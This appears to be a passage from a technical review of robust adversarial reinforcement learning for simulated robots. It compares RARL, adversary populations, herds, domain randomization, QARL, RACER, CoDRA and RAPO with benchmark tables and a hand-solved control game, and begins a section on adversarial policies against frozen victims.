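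They tested this on a hopper, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. They had chosen their training settings on the validation set, which is the grid of masses and frictions. The holdout set is the eight friction tests. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

| Body and test set | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
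| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-cheetah, holdout | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, holdout | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On the hopper, training against three adversaries clearly beat training against one, and its average score on the holdout set nearly matched that of domain randomization. In five of the eight holdout tests, the policies trained against three adversaries averaged about 2,190, compared with about 1,610 for domain randomization. But in the other three, where a single adversary had not helped, they scored about 600, more than 1,000 below domain randomization. Someone who cares about the worst case would therefore choose domain randomization here.

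More adversaries did not always help. On the hopper's holdout set, the reward rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that adversaries in a large population learn from too few episodes and that the protagonist learns to exploit their mistakes, but they did not establish this. *DiffFP* (2025), on training through repeated play against earlier opponents, makes a similar point about under-trained policies and adds that population methods often require more computation and remain sensitive to how the designer tunes the adversaries. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, the extra computation was negligible because the total number of simulated steps stayed the same and the computer could process the adversaries' networks together.

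Nor is it clear why populations help. They may approximate a mixed strategy, or they may simply make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving a single adversary a random number as an extra input. If the number stayed the same throughout an episode, the adversary could use it to pick a side for the wind. They did not try this. A related method combines one adversary's past and present behaviour. As the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes it, the adversary plays the mixture

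$$\sigma = (1-\eta)\,\bar\xi + \eta\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is its current best response and $\bar\xi$ is a network trained to imitate the average of its earlier best responses. With $\eta = 0.1$, the average has nine times the weight of the newest attack, so the protagonist cannot forget how to handle old attacks. Researchers have combined this method with RARL for driving.

### Where domain randomization lost, and where nothing helped much

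Domain randomization did worst on the half-cheetah, although it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that made up the validation set. It averaged 3864 on that set, compared with 5659 for ordinary training. Vinitsky and colleagues found that it had learned to do much better at low friction while giving up performance elsewhere. When they trained it on frictions from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, it became the most robust method, as they had expected.

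A preference for low friction cannot be the whole explanation. Domain randomization maximizes the average over its range, and the ordinary policy had a much higher average over the same range, so training failed to find a better policy that existed. Vinitsky and colleagues also suspect that optimization difficulties are partly responsible. Choosing a range that covers every plausible floor may therefore produce a worse policy than choosing a narrower one. Adversarial training doesn't require choosing a range, but it has its own settings, such as the budget and the number of adversaries.

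On the ant, training with adversaries made little difference on the validation set, however many there were, and the best gain over ordinary training was 1.6%. On the holdout set, training with one or five adversaries gave a 10% improvement, training with three gave 12.5%, and domain randomization gave 24%. Every method scored above 5,000 in four of the eight holdout tests and below 1,400 in the other four, where the ant could barely walk and training against adversaries helped very little.

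### Training against the worst few

Training on the average result over a population of adversaries can make the worst cases worse. Suppose that a protagonist earns 1,000 against each of seven adversaries and 100, 200 and 300 against the other three. An update that adds 50 against each of the seven and subtracts 100 against each of the three raises the average by 5. Training only against the worst adversary avoids this problem, but that adversary may represent conditions that would never occur. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller that performs worse in realistic conditions in order to cope with physically impossible ones.

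Their compromise is to train against the worst few adversaries of a group, which they call a herd. With $m$ adversaries, and $W_k$ standing for the $k$ that hurt the current protagonist most, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in W_k} R(\mu, \nu_i)$$

The experiments used $m = 10$ and $k = 3$. In each round, the program runs the protagonist against all ten adversaries, picks the three that leave it with the lowest reward, and updates only those three. It then runs all ten again, picks the worst three, and updates the protagonist on episodes against them. The update in the example above would lower the protagonist's average reward against the worst three by 100, so the program would reject it.

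Dong and colleagues also try to prove that a modest group of adversaries is enough. Their first theorem concerns fixed adversaries chosen to be sufficiently different from each other, and they conclude from it that the number needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the worst case is proportional to $1/\epsilon$. But the theorem's inequality sets only a minimum size for such a group, so it does not show that a small group suffices. Their second theorem does give a sufficient number. It assumes that a randomly drawn adversary lands within a distance $\epsilon$ of the worst one with a probability at least proportional to $\epsilon$. For a smooth distribution over networks with $d$ weights, that probability shrinks like $\epsilon^d$. Real networks have thousands of weights, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the probability is already roughly one in 100 for two weights and one in ten billion for ten.

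In practice the adversaries in a herd learn, so these theorems do not describe the algorithm directly. Dong and colleagues prove that if every adversary found its best response to the current protagonist, the most harmful one would do no more harm than a single perfect adversary. The same reasoning applies to the average of the three most harmful, because all three could copy the perfect adversary. A herd therefore reduces excessive caution only while its adversaries are imperfect and differ from each other. In the wind game, ten perfect adversaries facing a robot that leans north would all blow from the south, so they would be no better than one.

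Dong and colleagues compared the herd with RARL and with a population of ten adversaries that the protagonist trains against equally. In the hardest test, they held each finished policy fixed and trained new adversaries to beat it, using ten random seeds. The table gives the normalized return (higher is better) for versions built on TRPO and on PPO.

| Body and learning algorithm | One adversary | Population of ten | Worst three of ten |
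|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The herd did best in every row except the hopper with PPO, where a single adversary matched it and clearly beat the population, which scored only slightly higher than training without an adversary (0.65). Whether a population beats a single adversary can thus depend on the underlying learning algorithm. The comparison may also be unfair to populations, since Vinitsky and colleagues, who used batches of 100,000 steps, had found that more than three adversaries did not help on the hopper. Dong and colleagues used batches of 4,000 steps, so if ten adversaries had to share one, each would learn from about 400 steps per update.

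Dong and colleagues applied forces to chosen points on the body, as Pinto's group had done in 2017, so their results help test the conjecture that hand-placed forces explain the earlier gains. On the hopper with PPO, a single force adversary raised the score under random action noise from 0.72 to 0.94, which fits the conjecture. With TRPO, the algorithm Pinto's group used, the score rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. On the walker with TRPO, a single adversary gave no protection against newly trained attackers (0.34, compared with 0.36 without one). Placement probably explains only part of the difference between the two groups' results.

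Updating only the worst three adversaries also helped. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten on the hopper, the score against new adversaries fell from 0.84 to 0.63. To their surprise, the resulting protagonist did badly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

Testing a policy against newly trained adversaries is stricter than swapping seeds, because the attackers learn the weaknesses of the policy they will face. The result still depends on how thoroughly the testers search for damaging attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six robustly trained policies against 432 attackers that differ only in their training settings, and finds that settings effective against one policy often fail against others. Its evaluation uses 1,296 attackers of this kind (the 432 settings with three seeds each) and more than 1,000 of two other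 kinds, whereas earlier work used fewer, for example 30, 50 or 216. The herding experiments used ten attackers with one group of settings, so they may have missed the most damaging attacker.

Some recent work leaves policies trained without an adversary out of this test. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) ends by training an adversary against the frozen protagonist of RACER, a successor to RARL, and averages the results over five seeds on four MuJoCo tasks. It gives no score for soft actor-critic (SAC) in that comparison because SAC has no adversary of its own. But researchers can train an adversary against any frozen policy, as Pinto and colleagues did with their baseline in 2017. Without a score for SAC, the comparison ranks adversarial methods against each other but doesn't measure what training with an adversary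 adds.

### What later benchmarks found

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared RARL directly with domain randomization. They built each method on TD3, another standard learning algorithm, and trained it for five million steps with ten random seeds. They tested the policies on a grid of settings that varied three physical parameters of each robot, mostly masses and friction. Some settings were extreme. For example, the hopper's torso mass, normally 3.53, ranged from 0.1 to 3.0.

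The scores below are scaled so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. In M2TD3, the adversary chooses the simulator's masses and frictions directly, using a network that predicts the return for each choice.

| Body | Worst case: RARL | Worst case: domain randomization | Average: RARL | Average: domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.65 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.13 | 1.07 | −1.30 | 2.31 |
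| Hopper | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.99 | 2.08 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Walker | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.35 | 1.22 |

RARL improved worst-case performance on every body, but its average fell below that of ordinary training on three of the five. Domain randomization, which trains for average performance, had the best average on every body. It also beat RARL in the worst case on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. The humanoid results are too noisy to use, because they varied several times more across runs than between methods. The averaging method of Tessler and colleagues scored below ordinary TD3 in the worst case on all five bodies, though sometimes only slightly.

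M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance on every body except the half-cheetah, where domain randomization led by a margin that was not statistically significant. An adversary can therefore still be worthwhile. However, both methods trained on the parameters that the test varied, and a designer who does not know what will change in deployment lacks this advantage. The test also cannot settle Pinto's argument that no list of such parameters is complete, because it varied only listed parameters.

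The Robust-Gymnasium benchmark of Gu and colleagues covers far more kinds of disturbance. In their tests, random noise alone cut the score of a half-cheetah policy trained with PPO from 5751 to 901 when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected its observations, and to 3790 when the same noise affected its actions. They also tested four robust methods and concluded that current algorithms often fall short on challenging tasks, even when only one part of the system is disturbed. One of the four, OMPO, lost much of its performance on the ant task under varying wind and gravity. None of them trains against force adversaries, populations or herds, so the conclusion concerns robust reinforcement learning in general and doesn't rank those three approaches.

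The newest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), does include RARL. It tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms in 220 disturbance settings, with five seeds each. As a group, the robust methods did better than the standard ones at every level of disturbance, but their advantage shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest, on a scale normalized separately for each task.

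Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomization built on SAC scored highest when the physics changed. It also did best when actions arrived late, though it is not meant for that kind of change. A method trained against false observations did best under both false observations and altered actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is meant to address does not reliably predict where it will do well. They also note that the base algorithm accounts for part of each gain. RARL runs on PPO or TRPO in their library, so the difference between its scores and those of a SAC-based method is partly due to the learning algorithm. The library includes no method that trains against a population or herd of adversaries.

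Their tests on more realistic robots measured safety as well as reward. In a simulated drawer-opening task with a Franka arm, domain randomization built on PPO matched the 99.6% performance of a method that also penalizes uncertain safety outcomes. But the other method kept joint violations within the permitted limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization did so in none.

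## Why the joint training breaks down, and how the adversary is held back

Training against a single adversary sometimes produces a worse policy than training without one, partly because joint training can fail even when a good solution exists. Most remedies restrain the adversary, so it may no longer find the disturbances that hurt the protagonist most.

### What goes wrong

Making a robot fall is easier than keeping it upright, because a walking robot has to coordinate its joints for hundreds of steps, while the adversary may need only one well-timed push. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable control policy. Lee and Lee also note that in RARL the adversary can converge faster than the protagonist.

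An adversary that gets ahead, like one with too large a budget, leaves the protagonist little to learn from because it keeps putting the robot into states it cannot recover from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plots the states that a simulated walker visited during training with RARL. In many of them, the walker's torso was low and tilted, and it had almost no forward speed. The problem is worse in tasks with rare rewards. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) includes one such task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole. The adversary could easily keep the protagonist from earning any reward, and RARL did notably poorly.

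Reddi and colleagues also blame the shape of the objective. Gradient methods for two-player games have good guarantees when the return is concave in the protagonist's weights and convex in the adversary's, so that each player faces a single peak or valley. With neural networks neither condition holds, and a player can get stuck at a poor local solution. Even when both conditions hold, gradient steps can circle the solution without reaching it. Suppose the return is $xy$, the protagonist chooses $x$ to raise it and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or 64% after 100 steps.

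The fourth fault is in the critics, the networks that estimate the return from a given state and action. SAC trains two of them and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. With an adversary, the two can disagree widely, and the lower estimate can then be much too low. If the true value is 100, the protagonist learns from a value that is 5 too low when the critics output 95 and 105, but 30 too low when they output 70 and 130.

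### A game small enough to solve by hand

Joint training can break down without neural networks, noise or a complicated robot. Let the state be a single number $x$, such as a cart's distance from its target. The protagonist chooses a control $u$ and the adversary a push $d$:

$$x' = x + u + d, \qquad \text{cost} = x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 d^2$$

Control engineers work with costs instead of rewards, so here the protagonist minimizes the total cost and the adversary maximizes it. The adversary's disturbance has no hard limit, but it is penalized by $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared disturbance, so a larger $\gamma$ makes the adversary weaker.

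Suppose that the total future cost from state $x$, when both play their best, is $Px^2$. After the protagonist has chosen $u$, the adversary maximizes $P(x+u+d)^2 - \gamma^2 d^2$. If $P$ is greater than $\gamma^2$, a larger push always pays and there is no maximum. If $P$ is smaller, the maximum is $M(x+u)^2$, where $M = \gamma^2 P/(\gamma^2 - P)$. The protagonist then minimizes $u^2 + M(x+u)^2$, which gives $u = -\frac{M}{1+M}x$. Adding up the costs gives

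$$P^2 - P = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 - 1}, \qquad u = -(P-1)\,x, \qquad \text{provided } P < \gamma^2$$

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version of this equation for any linear system with quadratic costs. At $\gamma^2 = 2$ the solution is $P = 2$, which just fails the condition, so the game has a finite solution only if $\gamma^2$ exceeds 2. The last column of the table shows how much higher the cost of the robust control is than that of the best ordinary control when there is no disturbance.

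| Price $\gamma^2$ | $P$ | Protagonist's control | Extra cost without pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 1.618 | $-0.618x$ | 0 |
| 8 | 1.680 | $-0.680x$ | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1.758 | $-0.758x$ | 3.4% |
| 3 | 1.823 | $-0.823x$ | 7.0% |
| 2 or less | none | none | |

Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost that shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma^4$. In the table, doubling $\gamma$ from 4 to 8 cuts the extra cost by a factor of nearly five.

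If the protagonist uses the undisturbed optimum, $u = -0.618x$, and the adversary pushes with $d = 1$ at every step, the state settles at $x = 1/0.618 = 1.618$, where the control cancels the push. Each step then has a cost of $1.618^2 + 1 = 3.618$, minus the adversary's penalty for pushing. With a penalty of 3 per unit of $d^2$, the adversary gains 0.618 per step, and a push ten times as large gains a hundred times as much. A best-responding adversary can therefore do unbounded damage to this control whenever the penalty is below 3.618. For a control $u = -kx$ with $k$ between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of $1 + 1/k^2$.

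With a penalty weight of 3 on the adversary's disturbance, the game has a solution, $u = -0.823x$, but players who take turns finding their best responses may never reach it. If the protagonist starts with the control it learned without an adversary, the adversary can always gain by pushing harder, so it has no best response and training fails at the first step.

A more cautious start doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the protagonist starts with $u = -x$, which cancels the whole deviation at once. A push $d$ then adds only $2d^2$ to the protagonist's next cost but carries a penalty of $3d^2$, so the adversary's best response is not to push. The protagonist's best response to an adversary that never pushes is $u = -0.618x$, and the next adversary phase fails as before. With a penalty of $4d^2$, the same procedure works. Starting from $k = 0.618$ in $u = -kx$, the protagonist's successive gains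 are 0.840, 0.718 and 0.779, converging to 0.758.

### What Zhang, Hu and Başar proved

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed both kinds of failure in RARL on a system similar to this one, $x' = 2.7x - 0.45u - 0.15w$, where $w$ is the push and its penalty weight is 2.0736. They gave the learners exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the failures.

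In their first example, the protagonist's starting policy keeps the system stable when there is no disturbance, but the adversary has no best response to it. Even with step sizes as small as $10^{-10}$, the adversary's updates moved the system directly towards instability.

Their second example starts from $u = 6.6x$, a policy that is safe against any adversary under this penalty (the sign is positive because $u$ enters the equation with a minus sign). The adversary's training phase converges to $w = 2.56x$, and the protagonist's next phase then makes the system unstable. At $w = 2.56x$ the adversary's penalty is $2.0736 \times 2.56^2 x^2$, or about $13.6x^2$ per step, which counts as a gain for the protagonist. If the protagonist weakens its control to $u = 3x$, its own penalties are only $x^2 + 9x^2$, so it gains a net $3.6x^2$ per step. This gain grows with the state, so the protagonist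 does better by letting the state grow without bound. Training against a frozen adversary that pushes in proportion to the state can thus teach the protagonist to destabilize the system it is meant to stabilize.

Zhang and colleagues then prove that a modified procedure works if it starts from a robustly stabilizing policy, meaning one that keeps the system stable and limits the worst adversary to finite damage under the given penalty on disturbances. Before every update of the protagonist, the procedure fully computes the adversary's best response. The protagonist then takes one small gradient step instead of moving all the way to its own best response. If the step is small enough, every later policy is also robustly stabilizing, and the sequence converges to the solution at a rate of at least $1/N$ after $N$ steps.

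In the hand-solved game with a disturbance penalty of 3, this procedure starts from $k = 1$ with a step size of 1/14, the largest the theorem allows for that starting gain. The gain then falls to 0.857, 0.831 and 0.824, approaching 0.823. The protagonist still moves towards 0.618 at first, but the adversary responds again before the protagonist has moved far enough to be exploitable.

If the starting policy is not robustly stabilizing, Zhang and colleagues first adjust it to lower its H-infinity norm, which measures how much the system amplifies disturbances, until the condition holds. In the hand-solved game, this means raising the gain from 0.618 to just above 0.707, where $1 + 1/k^2 = 3$. After that, even simple updates of both players with equal step sizes converged in their one-dimensional example.

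The theorem covers linear systems with quadratic costs and exact updates, so it does not show that RARL must fail on a legged robot. Pinto and colleagues capped their adversary's force, which limited the damage it could do per step, so overtraining it would cause falls instead of infinite costs. Even on linear systems, single alternating updates worked well in Zhang and colleagues' simulations from robustly stabilizing starts, and sometimes from other starts. They leave open exactly which starting conditions these simpler methods need.

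Their procedure lets the adversary finish learning before every step of the protagonist. This seems to contradict the complaint that adversaries learn too fast, but their protagonist starts from a robustly stabilizing policy, which can survive its worst adversary, while a neural network with random weights can't. A fast adversary may therefore be harmful early in training but appropriate later. This remedy restrains the adversary less than any of the others. It slows the protagonist instead and finds the exact worst case for each policy, though the worst case for a neural network can't be computed exactly in practice.

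### Starting with a clumsy adversary

Reddi and colleagues begin with an adversary that acts largely at random and make it more capable as the protagonist improves. Their method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), adds a bonus for randomness to both players' objectives:

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; R(\mu,\nu) + \beta H(\mu) - \alpha H(\nu)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how random a policy is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are temperatures. The adversary's best policy then chooses each disturbance $d$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-Q(s,d)/\alpha)$, where $Q(s,d)$ is the protagonist's expected return after that disturbance. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with an expected return of 90 and another leaves it with 100. At a temperature of 100, the adversary chooses the more harmful push 52% of the time. At 10 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 almost always.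 Economists have used the same formula to model people who usually, but not always, pick their best option.

QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a probability distribution and gradually moves this distribution towards zero. Each move must keep the protagonist's expected return above a threshold $\xi$ and change the distribution by no more than a set amount. For a hopping task, Reddi and colleagues set $\xi = 5$ because they regard a lower return as a sign of a catastrophically poor policy. When the protagonist's return is below the threshold, the temperature stays the same or rises again.

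The QARL paper compared QARL with RARL and three other ways of easing the training, on 15 simulated control tasks. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the gradients to escape local solutions, and CAT strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule. Force Curriculum uses QARL's automatic schedule but applies it to the adversary's maximum force. The table shows the change relative to SAC trained without an adversary. "Performance" is the score against a new adversary trained to beat the finished protagonist, and "robustness" is the score without an adversary when masses, frictions and similar conditions change.

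| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Reddi and colleagues also call the first measure nominal performance, and it is unclear whether SAC's score came from a test against a new adversary. If it did, RARL protected a policy from new adversaries less well than no adversarial training. Force Curriculum's poor result suggests that how a designer restrains the adversary matters as much as whether they restrain it. However, Force Curriculum did comparatively well in a maze where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal against wind. It sometimes succeeded in wind four times as strong as in training, while RARL and the other baselines failed. QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and resisted the strongest wind.

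QARL's adversary becomes the ordinary worst-case adversary as the temperature approaches zero, so in principle the restraint is temporary. But if the protagonist never stays above the threshold, the adversary remains partly random and training ends before it has looked for the worst case. The gains were also less clear when another group tested QARL. In the RACER experiments, QARL scored slightly below RARL against new adversaries on two of four tasks and above it on the other two, with differences smaller than the spread between runs.

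### Sparing a protagonist that is already in trouble

RACER changes the adversary's reward instead of its schedule:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\left(r + R(s)\right)$$

$R(s)$ is a weighted sum of how far the state has gone past each of a set of danger thresholds, with weights that are adjusted during training. For the walker, the danger conditions are a torso height below 1.2, an uprightness below 1 and a forward speed above 2. With a weight of 1, a torso height of 0.9 reduces the adversary's reward by 0.3 per step. The adversary therefore has a reason to ease off once the walker starts to collapse, and even to help it up if the penalty this avoids is larger than the reward the walker regains.

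*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* compares this rule on the walker with an adversary that attacks harder in dangerous states and one that ignores danger. The rule produced the highest returns and the least variation between runs, while attacking harder destabilized training.

The added term makes the game no longer zero-sum, so the minimax theorem does not apply and the adversary is no longer trained to produce the protagonist's worst result. It is trained instead to reduce the protagonist's reward without knocking the robot down, so a push that only slows a walking robot can earn the adversary more reward than one that topples it.

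RACER's final test is stricter than its training because the new adversaries aim only to lower the protagonist's return. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
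| Cartpole, balancing | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average in every row, but five runs are too few to confirm its lead when results vary this much. Its 46-point lead over QARL on the walker is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, and its lead on the half-cheetah is an even smaller multiple.

RACER's other component addresses the disagreement between the two critics. It adds a penalty to their training loss:

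$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size and $\delta$ is a small constant. The chosen weight, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, is probably too small to explain an improvement. Both critics already learn to match the same target, which pulls them together. Based on the gradients of the two terms, the penalty strengthens this pull by a fraction of about $\lambda/2S$, which is one part in two million when $S$ is around 100.

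The results for different penalty weights also look more like noise than a real effect. The average scores on all four tasks were better than without the penalty at $\lambda = 10^{-2}$, worse at $10^{-3}$ and better again at $10^{-4}$. An ablation does suggest that the penalty makes training steadier. The heatmaps also show less disagreement between the critics in RACER than in QARL, but the two methods also differ in the adversary's reward.

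### Rewarding damage per unit of force

A price on disturbances needs a value, and the hand-solved game shows how much depends on it. Below 2 there is no solution, and between 2 and 3.618 there is one that training may not reach. Nobody knows these boundaries for a legged robot. Lee and Lee avoid the choice by training on a ratio:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\right]}$$

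The numerator is the total cost to the protagonist, the denominator is the total squared disturbance, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Their method, CoDRA, takes the logarithm of this ratio, which turns the adversary's gradient into a difference:

$$\nabla \ln J = \frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

$J_1$ is the numerator and $J_2$ the denominator. If the adversary makes every push 10% larger, the total squared disturbance rises by 21%, so the adversary benefits only if the protagonist's cost rises by more than 21%. In practice, the program divides each term by its average over the current batch of samples.

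In the hand-solved game, a constant push against $u = -0.618x$ has a ratio of 3.618 whatever its size, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder, and the runaway at a penalty of 3 cannot occur. The ratio still implies a certain level of caution. Among controls $u = -kx$, the worst-case ratio is lowest at $k = 1$, where it equals 2, so a protagonist that minimized it exactly would choose $u = -x$. When nobody pushes, the cost of this control is 24% higher than that of the ordinary optimum. Lee and Lee's protagonist may not settle on $u = -x$, because its gradient follows the cost alone and the ratio influences it only through the adversary.

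A ratio can also steer the adversary away from the most damaging push. Suppose a push of size 1 reduces the protagonist's reward by 5, and a push of size 5 topples it and reduces its reward by 50. Dividing each loss by the square of the push size gives ratios of 5 and 2, so the adversary chooses the smaller push. An adversary limited only by a maximum force of 5 would choose the larger one.

Lee and Lee's controller, CoDRA, nonetheless did well on the double pendulum. Under a constant sideways force of 4, it fell in 8% of episodes and the baselines in 54–100%. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, it fell in 78% and the baselines in 87–100%. To check whether a learned adversary was necessary, Lee and Lee also trained a controller against random forces. At a force of 2, its average cost was 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA. Averaged over changed masses, though, the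 two controllers did not differ significantly. With the upper link at twice its normal mass and the lower link at half, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the replacement method of Tessler and colleagues.

On the single pendulum, CoDRA's cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for training without an adversary, but the difference was not significant with 20 runs per method. All these tests used constant forces or changed masses. Lee and Lee acknowledge that this is not a worst-case evaluation and that their ratio has no H-infinity guarantee.

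### Replacing the adversary with a formula

An adversary that has to search for the worst disturbance can miss it. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that methods such as RARL examine only a limited set of disturbed systems, and that the worst one may lie between them. They therefore calculate the worst case from a formula. The formula allows any probability distribution $p$ over next states whose KL divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from the simulator's own distribution $\hat p$ is at most $\epsilon$:

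$$\min_{p} \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_{\eta \ge 0} \left\{ -\frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right] - \frac{\epsilon}{\eta} \right\}$$

$V$ is the value of the next state. The left side optimizes over all allowed distributions, while the right side, known as the dual form of the problem, optimizes over a single number $\eta$.

Suppose a step leads to a good state worth 100 with probability 90% and to a stumble worth 0 with probability 10%, so its expected value is 90. With $\epsilon = 0.0444$, the best $\eta$ is 0.0081, and the right side is 85.5 − 5.5 = 80. This is what the expected value would be if the probability of a stumble doubled to 20%. Making a stumble certain would take $\epsilon = \ln 10 = 2.3$, so an adversary with a small budget cannot do it.

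Solving for $\eta$ at every step would take too long, so Kim and Sreenath train a network to predict it from the state and action. The network replaces the adversary but applies no forces. Their method, RAPO, also trains on a group of simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. If $h_k$ is the policy's average value in simulator $k$ and $\rho_k$ its original weight, the new weight is proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. A second KL budget determines $\beta$.

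*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (2021) studies when a learning algorithm converges in the linear-quadratic case. It uses the fact that the solution of such an adversarial game is also the best policy for a risk-averse agent that weighs bad outcomes exponentially more heavily.

The formula covers every allowed distribution, but a distribution within a finite KL budget cannot give any probability to a next state that the simulator never produces. Many robot simulators are deterministic, so each produces only one next state for a given state and action. RAPO gets its spread of outcomes from the group of simulators, and at the best $\eta$ its estimate is never lower than the worst outcome sampled from them. If the real floor behaves in a way that none of the simulators can, the formula does not account for it, and an explicit adversary might not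 either.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. The load and cable were both twice the largest size used in training, and the random disturbances could also be twice as strong. RAPO never crashed, compared with crash rates of 25% for RARL, 12% for domain randomization and 40% for ordinary training. The paper reports these rates over 20 episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number, so the actual count is uncertain. If it was 20, zero crashes would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. Among flights that did not crash, the average tracking error was 9.4 cm for RAPO and 15.2 cm for RARL. The disturbances were random, and no adversary trained against the finished policy, so the result is better evidence of resistance to unfamiliar loads than of resistance to the worst case.

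## Opponents that win by making a trained robot fail

Training a new adversary against a finished policy is the most direct way to look for that policy's worst case. In a game between two robots, the adversary can be the other player. It controls only its own body, so it is limited to what a robot in that simulator could do, and it cannot apply forces without contact or change a mass between steps. Its policy is called adversarial if it wins by exploiting the weaknesses of one fixed victim.

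### The victim as part of the environment

A victim that no longer learns is a realistic target, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies*, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. With the victim's policy $\mu$ fixed, the attacker faces a one-player problem with these transitions and rewards:

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a^2) = \mathbb{E}_{a^1 \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\left[P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2)\right], \qquad r_\mu(s, a^2) = \mathbb{E}_{a^1 \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\left[r^2(s, a^1, a^2)\right]$$

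Here $a^1$ is the victim's action, $a^2$ the attacker's, $P$ the game's own transition probability and $r^2$ the attacker's reward. Suppose that in some state the victim lunges 80% of the time and waits otherwise, and that it falls in half of its lunges when the attacker kneels. For the attacker, kneeling in that state is an action that makes the victim fall with probability 0.4.

The attacker does not know $P_\mu$, even if it knows the simulator's physics, because $P_\mu$ also depends on the victim's choices. It therefore has to learn by playing against the victim. Gleave and colleagues allow unlimited play but no access to the weights or activations of the victim's network.

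### Four games between simulated robots

The victims came from an earlier project by Bansal and colleagues, who had trained them in the MuJoCo simulator and published their weights.

| Game | What the players try to do | Published victims |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | a kicker shoots at a goal that a goalkeeper defends | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it | 1 |
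| Sumo Humans | each humanoid tries to stay standing until the other has fallen | 3 |
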